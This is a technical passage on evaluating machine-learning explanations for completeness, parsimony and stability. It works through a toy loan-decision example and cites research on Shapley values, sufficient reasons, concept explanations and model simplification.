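Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. By this standard, the owner of any program can explain it perfectly by publishing every operation and parameter. The lender would need to publish only three questions and four outcomes. ResNet, an image classifier that Gilpin and colleagues use as an example, has about 50 million parameters to publish and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image.

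Most explanations leave things out on purpose. To find what is missing, the tester lists the model's inputs, steps and cut-offs, and marks which of them the explanation describes. Suppose Ana's letter mentions only high debt and short employment. It omits the payment check, the cut-offs of £8,000 and 12 months, and the fact that the lender declined her only because she had both problems. The payment check made no difference to her, but she needs the other two items to know how much to repay and whether repaying is enough.

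Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. The lender can also use the inventory to tell applicants what the letter leaves out.

### When a second reason is missing

A narrower test, which Nauta and colleagues call output-completeness, checks whether the explanation accounts for the prediction. Ben's path through the tree passes because a missed payment guarantees refusal. But the path leaves out a second sufficient reason for refusal, which would still apply if he cleared the missed payment.

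Sufficiency, which keeps only the named features, and comprehensiveness, which removes them, can reveal this problem when read together. In the table, a random yes or no again replaces each removed feature.

| Rationale for Ben | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0 |
| D and S | 0 | 0 |
| M and D | 0 | 1/4 |
| M, D and S | 0 | 3/8 |

In the first row, the worst possible comprehensiveness score combined with the best possible sufficiency score means that the remaining features also guarantee refusal, so the tester should look for another sufficient reason among them. The comprehensiveness score alone would suggest that the missed payment was irrelevant.

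This pattern appears only when the reasons have no feature in common. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a college that admits an applicant, Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam is enough for admission when combined with either the earlier application or the work experience. Removing the exam and the earlier application lowers Greg's chance of admission to one half, because the exam result is now random. The first reason therefore scores well on both measures, even though it leaves out his work experience.

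Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". Greg's is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience. Ben's is

M or (D and S).

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) shows that the complete reason also contains the contrastive explanations. In Ben's case, the same condition can take the form

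(M or D) and (M or S).

To escape refusal, Ben has to make one of the brackets false, and the two brackets are his two contrastive explanations from earlier.

Darwiche and Hirth also restrict the word "because" to decisions with exactly one sufficient reason. Ana's decision has only one, so the lender can say it declined her because of her high debt and short employment. No single "because" is correct for Ben, whose decision has two sufficient reasons, but the lender can write that it would have declined him even without the missed payment, because of his high debt and short employment. He would then know that clearing the missed payment is not enough. But a decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons, so the full list may be too long to send.

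Image classifiers can also have several sufficient reasons. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided each of 50,000 images into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. In the widest search, 79% of images had only one group when groups could not overlap, and 18% had between two and five. When groups could share one patch, 31% had between two and five. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that images tend to have several such groups. A single heatmap is therefore a poor guide for a substantial minority of images, but probably not for most.

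### Contributions that add up

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value. They come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. For a model with n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)].

The sum runs over every set A of the other features, and v(A) is the model's average output when the features in A have the applicant's values and the rest vary. As with Baseline Shapley, the result is the feature's average effect over all possible orders of the features, but here each step reveals one of the applicant's values instead of substituting it for the reference profile's value.

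Suppose each feature is equally likely to be yes or no. Before we know anything about Ana, the average decline rate is 5/8, because the lender declines five of the eight possible applicants. Revealing that she has no missed payment lowers it to 1/4, since the lender then declines only applicants with both high debt and short employment. Then revealing her high debt raises it to 1/2, and revealing her short employment raises it to 1. The first row of the table shows these changes.

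| Order of revealing | M | D | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, S | −3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| M, S, D | −3/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| D, M, S | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| S, M, D | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| D, S, M | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| S, D, M | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| **Average** | **−5/24** | **7/24** | **7/24** | **3/8** |

Every row starts at 5/8 and ends at 1, so its changes must add up to 3/8, and so must their averages.

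Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with gradients, moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for feature i along the line).

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this adding-up property "completeness". Suppose a network multiplies debt by employment risk, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At a point (t, t), the gradient for each feature is t, which averages 1/2 along the line. Each feature gets 1/2, and these add up to 1, the full change in output.

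Adding up the contributions is a useful check on a shortened list. If the lender showed Ana only her two largest contributions, they would total 14/24, more than the actual difference of 9/24. She could tell from the mismatch that something was missing, and the lender could fix the list by adding a line for "other factors, −5/24".

### Why adding up does not make an attribution true

Many different lists can add up to the same total. A list with 3/8 for Ana's payment record and zero for everything else would also have the right total, even though her payment record did nothing to cause the refusal.

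The correct list also depends on the reference. If the reference is an applicant with no warning signs, Ana's Shapley values are 0 for M and 1/2 each for D and S. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that there are many ways to apply Shapley values to a model, with very different results, even though people often justify the method by a theorem that only it satisfies certain axioms. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which studies networks for physical simulations, advises reporting the reference with the attribution. In one of its tests, two references had similar faithfulness scores but produced very different maps.

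Some Shapley values can look wrong. Ana's payment record has a value of −5/24, although it is not part of her only sufficient reason, which is high debt and short employment. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature, meaning one that appears in no sufficient reason, can have a non-zero value, while a relevant one can have a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest value, ignoring its sign, is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

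These papers conclude that Shapley values mislead decision-makers, which is true if people read a value as the feature's role in guaranteeing the decision. But the −5/24 correctly measures how much learning about Ana's payment record changes the expected outcome, averaged over the possible orders. A clean record does make refusal less likely for the average applicant. Ana's letter should give the features that guarantee the decision, so her lender should not choose its reasons by Shapley value alone.

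A more serious fault is that some versions assign credit to features the model does not use. Suppose a lender's model declines the half of applicants who have missed a payment, and those same applicants have also paid a late fee. If the analyst estimates unknown features from the known ones, learning about the fee reveals the refusal as surely as learning about the missed payment. Each feature therefore gets a value of 1/4, although the model does not use fees. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a diabetes model that used only three of its ten features. The other seven also received non-zero values. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical values, because any single measurement now identified the patient. If the analyst instead takes unknown features from a fixed reference input, unused features get a value of zero.

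*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result about methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, using these attributions to infer how the output responds to a change in a feature may be no better than random guessing.

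A complete attribution may not show how a small change in the input would affect the score. Suppose two risk models use debt as their only feature, and both give a score of 0 for no debt and 10 for Ana's debt of £9,000. With no debt as the reference, a complete method must give her debt a contribution of 10 in both models. But at £8,500, the score could be 9 in one model and 11 in the other, so repaying £500 would lower her risk score in the first and raise it in the second. Ana needs to know how the score changes near £9,000, but the attribution covers only the total change from no debt.

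Such mistakes occur in applied work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on the overall result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model repeatedly. The theorem does not apply to linear models, where most attribution methods correctly recover the model. For the lender's tree, changing one answer and following the new path is simpler than computing any attribution.

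### Whether a set of concepts is complete

A concept explanation can omit a property that the model uses but nobody has named. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this by trying to predict the correct labels from the concept scores alone:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing).

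A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they recover all of the model's accuracy. In the lender's case, the missed payment alone predicts seven of the eight decisions, so it scores (7/8 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 0.75. Despite this fairly high score, predictions based on the missed payment alone are wrong for every applicant like Ana. If the explanation includes high debt and short employment but leaves out the missed payment, it scores only 0.25.

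The score doesn't have to rise steadily as someone adds concepts. Suppose a lender declined applicants who had exactly one of two warning signs. Knowing only one sign would be no better than guessing and would score 0, while knowing both would score 1. Yeh and colleagues give an example with many concepts, in which leaving out any one lowers the score from 1 to 0.

They also applied the measure to a network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy. Four automatically discovered concepts scored 0.97, which implies an accuracy of about 89% from the concepts alone. They then divided the score among the concepts with Shapley values. By definition, the shares should add up to the overall score, but the four published shares total only 0.90, so they may be approximations.

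This measure compares predictions with the correct labels rather than with the model's outputs, so a set of concepts could match the model's accuracy while making different mistakes. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the error in recovering the model's outputs from the concepts. The paper proves that this error is small if the concepts can accurately rebuild the network's intermediate numbers and small changes in those numbers do not greatly change the network's output.

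Whether the contributions add up is a separate question from whether they fully explain the original model. When the steps after the concepts are linear, the contributions add up exactly to the rebuilt model's output, which can differ from the original's. If the original model scores an image at 10 and the rebuilt one scores it at 8, contributions of 5 and 3 account for the rebuilt score but miss 2 points of the original. The explanation should list those 2 points as unexplained, as Steerling-8B does with its residual.

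### Whether every case gets an explanation

Coverage is the share of cases for which an explanation exists. A tree or scorecard covers every applicant automatically, but a summary may not. Suppose the lender publishes two rules: it declines applicants with a missed payment, and it approves applicants with no missed payment and low debt. Both are true, but they cover only six of the eight possible applicants, and Ana is one of the two left out.

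Adding "we assess all other applications individually" would raise coverage to 100% without giving Ana any information. A tester should therefore count only explanations that indicate the outcome, and measure coverage separately for refused applicants, who are more likely to ask for reasons.

Limits on length also reduce coverage. When Shitole and colleagues allowed at most ten patches, their search found a sufficient explanation for about 80% of images, and the rest needed more patches, up to the entire image. With the same limit, two heatmap methods found sufficient explanations for about 50%.

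### What people understand from a fuller explanation

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more complete or more truthful (or "sound", in their terms). Seventeen people with no background in computer science each received up to eight song recommendations, with explanations on paper. The system chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees.

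The researchers varied soundness by explaining the real trees or a simpler imitation of them. They varied completeness mainly by changing how many similar listeners they showed and whether they included an overview of the whole process.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
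| Medium | Medium | One tree imitating the real ones | 10 | No |
| High | Low | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A tree with a single question | 15 | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Most people who received the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to work best. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the fullest and most truthful version. People in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features correctly and 4.6 incorrectly, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups.

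Participants who saw highly sound but incomplete explanations were among the worst at understanding the system, and many struggled with the detailed trees. Those who saw explanations with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average understanding, but they also gave the three lowest trust ratings. Some people noticed that the one-question tree kept showing the same implausible reason.

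Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but their evidence is thin. Each group had only four or five people, and the versions differed in several ways at once. The researchers also measured how well people understood a music recommender, not what happened when people acted on false reasons. A listener loses little by wrongly believing that loudness explains a song choice, but Ana could waste months acting on a false reason for why she was refused.

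The observations about omissions are probably more reliable, because they applied to every participant. All of them at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a sheet listing every feature it used. Participants also could not tell an untruthful explanation from an incomplete one. The group given explanations with low soundness and high completeness rated them as slightly more sound than complete.

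Later work supports fuller explanations. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a study in which people predicted how a network would classify partly covered images that had several sufficient explanations. Showing these explanations together raised their accuracy from 57% to 86%, while single heatmaps made no significant difference. The fuller display also showed how removing individual patches lowered the network's confidence, so the gain may not come only from seeing several explanations.

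*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* found that showing people all the detail at once did not consistently help them critique a system. When people could open the detail step by step, they took in more of it, with about the same mental effort as those who read summaries. People found summaries comfortable, but that did not mean the summaries gave them enough information.

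In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that people don't infer things the explanation never stated. Ben's letter could pair "you missed a payment" with "clearing it will not be enough on its own", and give the cut-offs for debt and employment on a second page.

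## Checking parsimony: how short can the explanation be, and at what cost?

A letter that included everything would be too long for most applicants to use. Researchers usually measure parsimony by counting the parts of an explanation, because counting requires no study participants.

### What to count

The table lists common size measures and applies them to the lender. Subhash and colleagues collected most of the measures for rules and attributions.

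| Format | Usual counts | The lender's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Questions, leaves, depth | 3 questions, 4 leaves, depth 3 |
| Rule set | Rules, conditions in the longest rule, total conditions, repeated features | 2 rules, 2 conditions in the longest, 3 in total |
| Linear model or scorecard | Non-zero weights | 3 |
| Additive model | Curves and pairwise interactions | 1 of each |
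| Feature attribution | Non-zero values, entropy, effective complexity | 2 non-zero values for Ana |
| Examples | Cases shown | 3, with three nearest neighbours |

Counting the non-zero values in an attribution treats a value of 0.001 the same as one of 0.9. Entropy takes the sizes into account:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs. If Ana's attribution is split equally between debt and employment, the entropy is 0.69. If one feature has 90% of the total and five others have 2% each, the entropy is only 0.49, although there are six numbers to read instead of two. Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy may not match people's own sense of complexity.

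Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance when all the other features vary. Ben's attribution has three non-zero values (2/3, 1/6 and 1/6), but its effective complexity is one, because his missed payment guarantees refusal. The effective complexity of Ana's attribution depends on the tolerance. If the other features are random, her high debt alone leads to refusal three times in four, an error of 1/4, so the effective complexity is two at a tolerance of 0.1 and one at 0.3.

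Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubt that any single measure could work for every format. The lender's policy has four leaves as a tree, three weights as a scorecard, and one curve and one interaction as an additive model, yet every version makes the same decisions. These counts also leave out the work of using the explanation, such as adding up points or reading a heatmap. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim borrow Munroe's example of driving directions that fit in one sentence but that hardly anyone could follow: take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents.

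Even two models with the same format and size can differ in how easy they are to read. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat reading as a series of steps, such as learning one coefficient or one split at a time. They give a model of children's ages with standardised features:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight.

A reader who knows neither coefficient has an average squared error of 2.04. Learning the height coefficient first lowers the error to 1.13, and then learning the weight coefficient lowers it to 0.25. Learning the weight coefficient first raises the error to 4.74, because that coefficient is negative even though heavier children tend to be older. The negative sign makes sense only when height is also taken into account. The model has two coefficients either way, but presenting weight first misleads the reader until they learn the height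 coefficient.

### The size of the model and the size of one explanation

In a linear model or scorecard, an auditor and an applicant both have to look at every term. In a tree, an applicant needs only one path, and the size of the tree does not determine its length. If every question is yes-or-no, a tree with eight leaves always has seven questions, but its longest path can contain anywhere from three to all seven.

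The lender's tree has three questions. Four of the eight possible applicants get a decision after one question, two after two questions, and two after all three, for an average of 1.75 questions. Removing the redundant payment condition shortens Ana's explanation from three conditions to two without changing the tree. A lender that wants shorter letters should therefore measure the length of the letters, since a smaller model doesn't guarantee shorter letters.

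### What the lender loses by simplifying

Suppose the lender wants to publish a one-line summary of its policy.

| Summary | Conditions named | Agrees with the tree on | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everyone | 0 | 5 of 8 | All three approved applicants |
| Decline only for a missed payment | 1 | 7 of 8 | Ana |
| Decline for a missed payment or high debt | 2 | 7 of 8 | The applicant with only high debt |
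| Decline if any two conditions hold | 3 | 7 of 8 | Carla |
| Decline for a missed payment, or for high debt with short employment | 3 | 8 of 8 | Nobody |

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) describes this trade-off with a function that gives the smallest error any explanation of a given size can achieve. Rao measures size by program length, but counting conditions works for this example. The smallest possible error is 3/8 with no conditions, 1/8 with one or two, and zero with three. A second condition doesn't reduce the error, although it can change which applicant the error affects.

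The three summaries that agree on seven applicants cause different kinds of harm. Ana and Carla would each apply after reading a summary that predicted approval, then receive a refusal that the summary could not explain. The applicant with only high debt might never apply, although the lender would have approved the loan, and the lender would probably never learn of the mistake.

How often each summary is wrong depends on who applies. Suppose 10% of applicants have only a missed payment, 3% have a missed payment and another warning sign, and 2% resemble Ana. The missed-payment summary is right for 98% of applicants and the any-two summary for 90%. Among refused applicants, who are more likely to want an explanation, the figures are 87% and 33%.

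An average can also obscure the fact that most of the error falls on one group, as with the surrogate that matched the lender's model better for men than for women. Rao distinguishes expected error, which is an average, from worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement on any input. Every summary in the table except the last fails completely on worst-case error, because each gives at least one applicant the opposite of the model's decision.

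### From a 42-feature equation to a tally

Lumadjeng and colleagues measured what simplification costs on four financial datasets. They started with equations that multiply together powers of the features, such as the 42-feature equation for loan default, and derived four shorter forms:

- The pruned equation keeps the features with the largest exponents, ignoring signs. The researchers kept as few features as they could without losing more than 0.01 in accuracy on validation data.
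- The directional rule replaces each remaining exponent with +1 or −1, so it keeps the direction of each effect but not its strength.
- The scorecard turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition, split at the median, and gives it one to five points in proportion to its exponent.
- The tally gives every condition one point.

In one training run, pruning reduced the loan equation to seven features. The scorecard gave five points each for high total interest received and low total payments, two each for a long time since the last payment and a small last payment, and one each for the other three conditions. It predicted default for borrowers with at least 11 of the 17 points, while the tally did so for those who met at least six of the seven conditions. A borrower who met only the four conditions worth the most points would have 14 points, so only the scorecard would predict default.

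Lumadjeng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much pruning can change the logarithm of the score:

|full − pruned| ≤ L × Σ |βⱼ|.

The sum covers the exponents of the dropped features, and L is the largest absolute logarithm that a rescaled feature can have, about 4.6 here. Dropping exponents of 0.01 and 0.02 changes the log-score by at most 0.14, or the score itself by about 15%. This limit holds for every borrower, not just on average, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful as the sum grows. If 35 features with exponents of 0.05 each are dropped, the bound allows a score to change more than 3,000-fold. The bound supports dropping the smallest exponents first, but it does not guarantee an accurate result.

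The first number in each table cell is accuracy (PR-AUC), which measures how well the scores rank actual defaults or frauds near the top. A random ranking would have a PR-AUC about equal to the share of such cases, given in brackets. The second number is fidelity (Kendall's τ_b), which is 1 if the short form ranks cases in the same order as the full equation and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

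| Dataset | Full equation | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (0.101) | 0.886 / 1 | 0.885 / 0.85 | 0.642 / 0.57 | 0.329 / 0.21 | 0.300 / 0.20 |
| Account fraud (0.094) | 0.647 / 1 | 0.647 / 0.85 | 0.639 / 0.83 | 0.333 / 0.67 | 0.291 / 0.66 |
| Credit-card default (0.221) | 0.380 / 1 | 0.377 / 0.82 | 0.381 / 0.74 | 0.303 / 0.38 | 0.334 / 0.53 |
| Card fraud (0.002) | 0.677 / 1 | 0.675 / 0.70 | 0.621 / 0.61 | 0.018 / 0.26 | 0.017 / 0.41 |

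Pruning barely reduced accuracy, but it changed the rankings. When there are few ties, a fidelity of 0.85 means that the pruned equation reverses the order of about one pair of borrowers in 13. This is a problem if the lender decides with the full equation and explains with the pruned one. If it uses the pruned equation for both, the explanation is again the model itself, so it is fully faithful. On the credit-card data, the lender could even use the directional rule for both, because it was as accurate as the full equation despite a fidelity of only 0.74.

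The largest losses came from turning amounts into yes-or-no conditions. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cut-offs at the median to isolate this effect, so half of all payments met each condition. Such a condition does little to identify fraud, because only 0.17% of the card payments were fraudulent. The losses therefore reflect a crude conversion, and a scorecard that learned its cut-offs from data might do much better.

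The cost of the directional rule can often be predicted in advance. Lumadjeng and colleagues use the exponents and the covariance of the logged features to calculate ρ, the correlation between the full and directional log-scores, and then estimate fidelity as

τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ.

A correlation of 0.9, for example, gives a predicted fidelity of 0.71. The predictions were off by an average of 0.017 on three datasets, but by 0.236 on the account-fraud data, because its main features were small counts that produced many tied scores.

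Thirty-six people then rated the four short forms for the loan and account-fraud models, without seeing how accurate they were. They found all three simplified rules easier to understand than the pruned equation. In a basic comprehension check, though, 92–100% of answers were correct for every form, including the equation. Preferences depended on profession:

| Preferred for practical use | 14 finance and risk professionals | 20 AI researchers |
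|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

This was a small study of stated preferences, and nobody used the rules to make real decisions. The directional rule, which the finance professionals liked best, can also mislead as an explanation. As worded, it predicts default when interest received is high, total payments are low, and so on. The classifier multiplies and divides the actual amounts and compares the result with a threshold, but the wording reads like a list of conditions that must all hold. A borrower who fails one condition may still be flagged, and nobody could work out the decision from the wording alone. The scorecard is less accurate, but anyone can apply it by hand.

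### Condensing a random forest

Random forests are harder to shorten because they combine the outputs of hundreds of trees. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of condensing forests of 500 trees, using 67 real datasets and 11 simulations in which the variables affecting the outcome were known.

Nine of the methods fit a readable model to the forest's predictions. The other three use the forest's own structure. MRT selects the tree most similar to all the others, ART builds a new tree to resemble the forest's trees, and inTrees turns paths from the forest into an ordered rule list. For most of the tree methods, the researchers required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases, which limits a tree to ten leaves and nine questions.

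The best method depended on the aim.

| Aim | Numerical outcomes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM, the closest on 23 of 28 real datasets | inTrees, then CTree and OC-CART |
| Match the forest's use of variables | MRT on real data, node harvest in simulations | MRT |
| Keep the model small | ART | ART |
| Predict the true outcome | SLIM | inTrees, with CTree as an alternative |
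| Use the true variables and avoid irrelevant ones (simulations only) | Node harvest and inTrees | inTrees and ART |

SLIM here is a tree with a small model in each leaf and is unrelated to the scorecard method of the same name. CTree and OC-CART are single trees fitted to the forest's predictions, and node harvest averages overlapping rules.

A method could match the forest's predictions without using the same variables. In simulations with linear effects, a linear model reproduced the predictions well but had low similarity to the forest in the variables it used. In another simulation, the outcome depended on an exclusive-or rule, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best in that simulation, but its similarity in variables was also low. In two simulations, MRT matched the forest's variables best and its predictions worst.

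One reason is that most of these methods learn only from the forest's outputs, so they can use any variables that reproduce those outputs, just as a rule about late fees could imitate one about missed payments. Short explanations also can't avoid some mismatch. In one simulation, 50 variables each had a small effect, so a tree with nine questions has to leave out at least 41 of them. MRT probably predicts poorly for a different reason, since a single tree from a forest contains errors that the full forest averages out.

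A lender that used a close surrogate to tell applicants what counted against them could therefore name the wrong features. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend checking predictions, variables and size together, and choosing the simplest stable model that does not perform meaningfully worse than the alternatives. The lender should also check whether it needs the forest. In the simulation with a few large effects, a decision tree trained directly on the outcomes predicted them better than any of the 12 methods.

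The study also shows that size comparisons can be misleading. In the simulations with numerical outcomes, ART used three or four splits, node harvest up to 103 and MRT up to 671. GUIDE, which builds a tree with a linear model in each leaf, often made no splits and so had a size of zero, even though it still contained a linear equation. SLIM's split count also left out the coefficients in its leaves.

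The rankings could change with better settings, since Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly used recommended or default ones. Node harvest's results on real data are especially uncertain, because it worked on only 13 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes.

### Whether people prefer shorter rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that short rules are easier to read and to prove wrong. Short rules also tend to cover more cases, which makes estimates of their accuracy more reliable. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, people generally answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately.

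A rule that identifies something may describe it poorly. An animal with a trunk is an elephant, but someone who knew only that rule would not know that elephants are large, heavy and grey. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred naive Bayes explanations, which listed all the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a later study of 100 students, Allahyari and Lavesson found that the students considered larger models more comprehensible for a labour dataset and smaller models more comprehensible for a contact-lens dataset. The students were expected to know the subject of the labour dataset but not that of the contact-lens dataset.

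Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of rules, one longer than the other but covering about as many cases, and asked which was more plausible. For example, one rule might identify an edible mushroom by its smell alone, and the other by its gills, stalk, ring and spores. Across 158 pairs and 1,002 judgments, people tended to find longer rules more plausible for mushrooms (a correlation of 0.37 between length and plausibility) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference for traffic accidents or films.

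Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means both groups of people, whereas "and" in a rule requires every condition to hold for the same case. When the researchers admitted only people who passed questions about this meaning, the preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

Another experiment showed people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. People found more accurate rules more plausible, but wider coverage did not make a rule more plausible to them. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). A one-point difference means very little with only 55 films, but people who ignore coverage may choose the longer rule. Extra conditions often raise a rule's accuracy on past data while reducing the number of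 cases it covers, so ignoring coverage favours rules that may be less accurate on new cases.

These results are a reason not to assume that the shortest rule is the most convincing, but they do not show that longer explanations are better. The workers judged plausibility, which is separate from fidelity, and did not have to apply the rules. Adding "no missed payment" to Ana's letter might make it look more thorough but would mislead her. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a better option from Gamberger and Lavrač, who listed supporting factors alongside a rule without making them part of it. Medical experts found the rules more plausible when these factors were listed. In Ana's letter, a separate sentence naming the data the lender considered could serve the same purpose.

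### Limits on simplifying without error

The lender can remove redundant conditions from a path, or replace its tree with a three-line scorecard, without changing any decision. Rao proves that such simplification has a limit. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given function. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, so it could not be shorter than the model's shortest program.

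The theorem therefore leaves room for short explanations. A model with millions of parameters might have a much shorter equivalent, though no general method can calculate the length of the shortest one. Any explanation shorter than that must be wrong on at least one input, but such inputs may never occur in practice. If nobody like Ana ever applied, the missed-payment rule would make no mistakes on real applicants.

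Rao also shows that, for functions that change gradually, the size of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of features but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. For example, a table that divides each feature into ten ranges and gives one output for each combination needs 1,000 entries for three features and a million for six. Doubling the number of ranges for three features increases the table only to 8,000 entries. This is the worst case, and many real models have simpler patterns, but it suggests that a lender should try dropping features before rounding their values. The results of Lumadjeng and colleagues fit this advice, since dropping features reduced accuracy far less than turning amounts into yes-or-no conditions did.

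Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit for systems with random outputs, such as chatbots and image generators. They show that four things cannot all hold: a complex task, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness, they mean that someone could calculate the probability of every output from the explanation. Ignoring small terms, their inequality is

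length of the explanation + average surprise ≥ average complexity of the correct output.

The model's surprise is low when it gives the correct output a high probability. If a correct output takes 1,000 bits to describe even when the input is known, and the model's average surprise is 200 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least roughly 800 bits. With a much shorter explanation, one could compress the outputs further than is possible.

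The inequality hardly matters for a loan decision, because "approve" or "decline" takes only one bit to describe. It matters much more for a chatbot that writes long answers. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers of such systems should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the behaviour that matters for the application.

Despite both limits, a short explanation of a single decision can be exactly true. "The lender declines everyone with high debt and short employment" fits on one line and has no exceptions. It doesn't cover applicants like Carla, but that doesn't make it false. "The lender declines only for missed payments" is just as short, but it is wrong about Ana.

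## Checking stability: do similar cases and repeated runs get similar explanations?

Even a true explanation is hard to rely on if it changes for no good reason. For example, the lender might print Ana's letter twice and find a different reason in the second copy, or send a quite different letter to someone with almost the same file. The table lists three tests of stability.

| What changes | What stays the same | A suitable measure |
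|---|---|---|
| The applicant's data, slightly | Model and method | Largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input |
| The method's random choices | Applicant and model | Share of the top features that two runs have in common |
| The model, for an equally accurate one | Applicant and method | Correlation between the two rankings of features |

An explanation can pass one stability test and fail another. Reading Ana's path off the lender's tree gives the same result every time, but the path might be quite different if the lender trained a new tree.

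### Small changes to the input

Let E(x) be the explanation of input x, written as a list of numbers. Subhash and colleagues collect several measures of how much E changes near x. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of x. Local stability divides each change by the distance between the inputs:

local stability = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ within distance r of x.

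Despite the name, a low value is good. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average, so changing only the debt always gives a ratio equal to the absolute value of the debt's weight.

The lender's tree has no such limit. Ana's Shapley values, measured against an applicant with no warning signs, are 1/2 each for debt and employment as long as she owes more than £8,000. At exactly £8,000 the tree approves her and both values drop to zero, a change of √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71. The ratio is 0.71 per pound between debts of £8,001 and £8,000, and 71 per pound between £8,000.01 and £8,000. It grows without limit as the debts get closer, while max-sensitivity stays at 0.71.

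This instability is correct, because the decision itself changes at £8,000. Testers can avoid penalising it by comparing only neighbours with the same prediction, but even those neighbours can correctly get different explanations. Take two applicants with no missed payments and long employment, one owing £8,000 and the other £8,001. The tree approves both, the first for having no missed payments and low debt, the second for having no missed payments and long employment despite high debt. A tester can see that the two cases reached different leaves of the tree, but with a neural network it is much harder to tell whether the model's reasons changed or the explanation method introduced the difference.

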